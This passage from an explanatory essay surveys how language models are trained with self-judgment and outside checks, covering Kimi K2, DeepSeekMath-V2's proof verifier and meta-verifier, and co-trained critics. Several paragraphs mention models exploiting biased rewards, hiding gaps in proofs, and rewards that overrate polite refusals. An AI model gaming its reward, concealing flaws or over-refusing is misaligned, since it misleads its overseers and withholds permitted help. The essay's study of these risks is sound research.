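The generator's main defence is to ignore any string it has produced before, much as developers try to remove machine-written text from training data. It also has to limit what it outputs at the start. Otherwise, the opponent could show it one genuine example and then only its own strings, which would teach it nothing about the language. A self-rewarding loop trains almost entirely on the model's own outputs, so it can't discard them and has to rely on the model's verdicts to make them useful.

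### Where no check exists

Defenders of self-judgment can reply that outside checks are available mainly where developers need self-judgment least, since no script can check the quality of writing such as a eulogy. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends combining a model's critiques of its own work with external validation "when available". In the news experiment, the best selection method compared each summary with one that a professional had already written, but a developer who has professional summaries can train on them directly.

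Developers can't check every answer, but they may not have to. To estimate φ and ψ, people could grade a few hundred of the model's answers and count how many good and bad ones the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 80% of the good recipes and 70% of the bad ones, ψ/φ is 0.875 and p* is only 0.53, so the judge is hardly better than no filter. This estimate is rough because recipes are not simply right or wrong, but Feng and colleagues found that a similar one predicted the results for news summaries.

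People can also supply criteria instead of grades. Yang and colleagues describe Baichuan M2, a medical model whose training used a simulated patient and a generator of grading criteria to assess conversations over several turns, which have no answer key. They note that the reward "remains human-grounded" because medical records, real conversations and human standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

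### Kimi K2's self-critique

Developers can also use outside checks where they exist and self-judgment elsewhere. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, with reinforcement learning on tasks with and without such checks at the same time (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*). For mathematics, logic and programming, the rewards came from known answers and test suites. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers in pairs. Moonshot gives writing a research report as an example of a task that is hard to verify.

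Outside signals shape these comparisons through preference data and written criteria. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model as a judge on public and in-house preference data. During training, the judge compared answers using the written criteria. Some of these express the company's values, some are meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and the data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The judge had to apply certain criteria but could weigh the rest against its own assessment of quality.

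The third signal comes from the tasks with known results. As the model trained on them, its latest attempts were used to update the judge. If the model solves an equation four times and the answer key marks two of the solutions as correct, the judge can learn to prefer those two. It might later apply the same methods, such as checking each claim before accepting a confident conclusion, when comparing two reports on the housing market. Yuan and colleagues' judge also changed with the actor, but nothing corrected it after the seed training.

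The team says that this grounds the judge's more subjective verdicts in verifiable data, and credits the approach with improvements in creative writing, among other areas. But its description of the judge includes no comparison with a version that lacked these updates, so their contribution is unknown. An answer key for equations also can't be used to check whether a wedding toast is moving. Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment with J1 gives some reason for doubt, because training partly on mathematics problems with known answers hardly changed the 70B judge's agreement with human rankings.

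Self-judgment was also only one part of Kimi K2's training. The team added hand-selected examples to the reinforcement-learning objective so that the model would not forget them, and a separate judge model checked for factual claims that the context didn't support. If the finished model writes well, that isn't strong evidence that self-judgment was the cause.

### DeepSeek's proof checker

Mathematical proofs are a middle case. A proof is either valid or not, but a "Show that" problem has no final number for a script to compare with an answer key. Even when a problem does have a numerical answer, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning, and a reward based on final answers would still reinforce the faulty reasoning.

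*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs. The method alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the writer. The writer also learns to find and fix problems in its own proof before submitting it, because the training rewards it for finding gaps instead of hiding them.

A verifier might reject a proof, good or bad, because of an error that isn't there, and the grade alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. DeepSeek therefore added meta-verification, which checks the problems that the verifier reports. This second check only has to examine the line that the verifier objects to, which is a narrower task than comparing two whole verdicts, as Wu and colleagues' meta-judge did. The paper reports that meta-verification greatly reduced the number of invented problems.

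To keep improving the verifier, DeepSeek spent more computing power on checking proofs that were increasingly hard to verify, and used the results as labels without human annotation. The paper presents this as a way to improve an existing verifier, so it doesn't show that a verifier could develop without outside labels. Repeated checks also can't correct an error that the verifier and the meta-verifier share.

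This approach is easier to use for proofs than for most open-ended tasks, because a mathematician can confirm that a gap the verifier identifies exists. No comparable test can settle a judge's criticism that a short story has a flat ending.

### Freezing the judge again

Some recent systems let the evaluator adapt but still rely on an outside reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) so that the critic's advice keeps up with the agent's abilities. A separate reward model measures how much the agent improves, and both the agent and the critic learn from that measurement. The paper acknowledges that if this reward is biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias instead of giving useful advice, and the agent may pick up the same fault.

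*Reward Engine* (2026), which also deals with agents on open-ended tasks, returns to a frozen judge. It tests a reward against counterexamples before any use, then keeps it fixed during use. For a travel-planning agent, a counterexample might be a detailed itinerary that sends the traveller to a museum on the day it is closed. If the reward scores this itinerary highly, the system repairs the reward and accepts the repair only if the new version passes a test on the cases collected so far. Programmers use the same procedure, called regression testing, to check that fixing one bug doesn't bring back another.

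Freezing the reward during use keeps the judge from drifting along with the actor. The reward can still improve between periods of use, when the system can test each change, which partly meets Yuan and colleagues' objection to frozen reward models. But the protection depends on the quality of the counterexamples. For instance, a reward that overrates polite refusals will keep doing so until a test case exposes the error.
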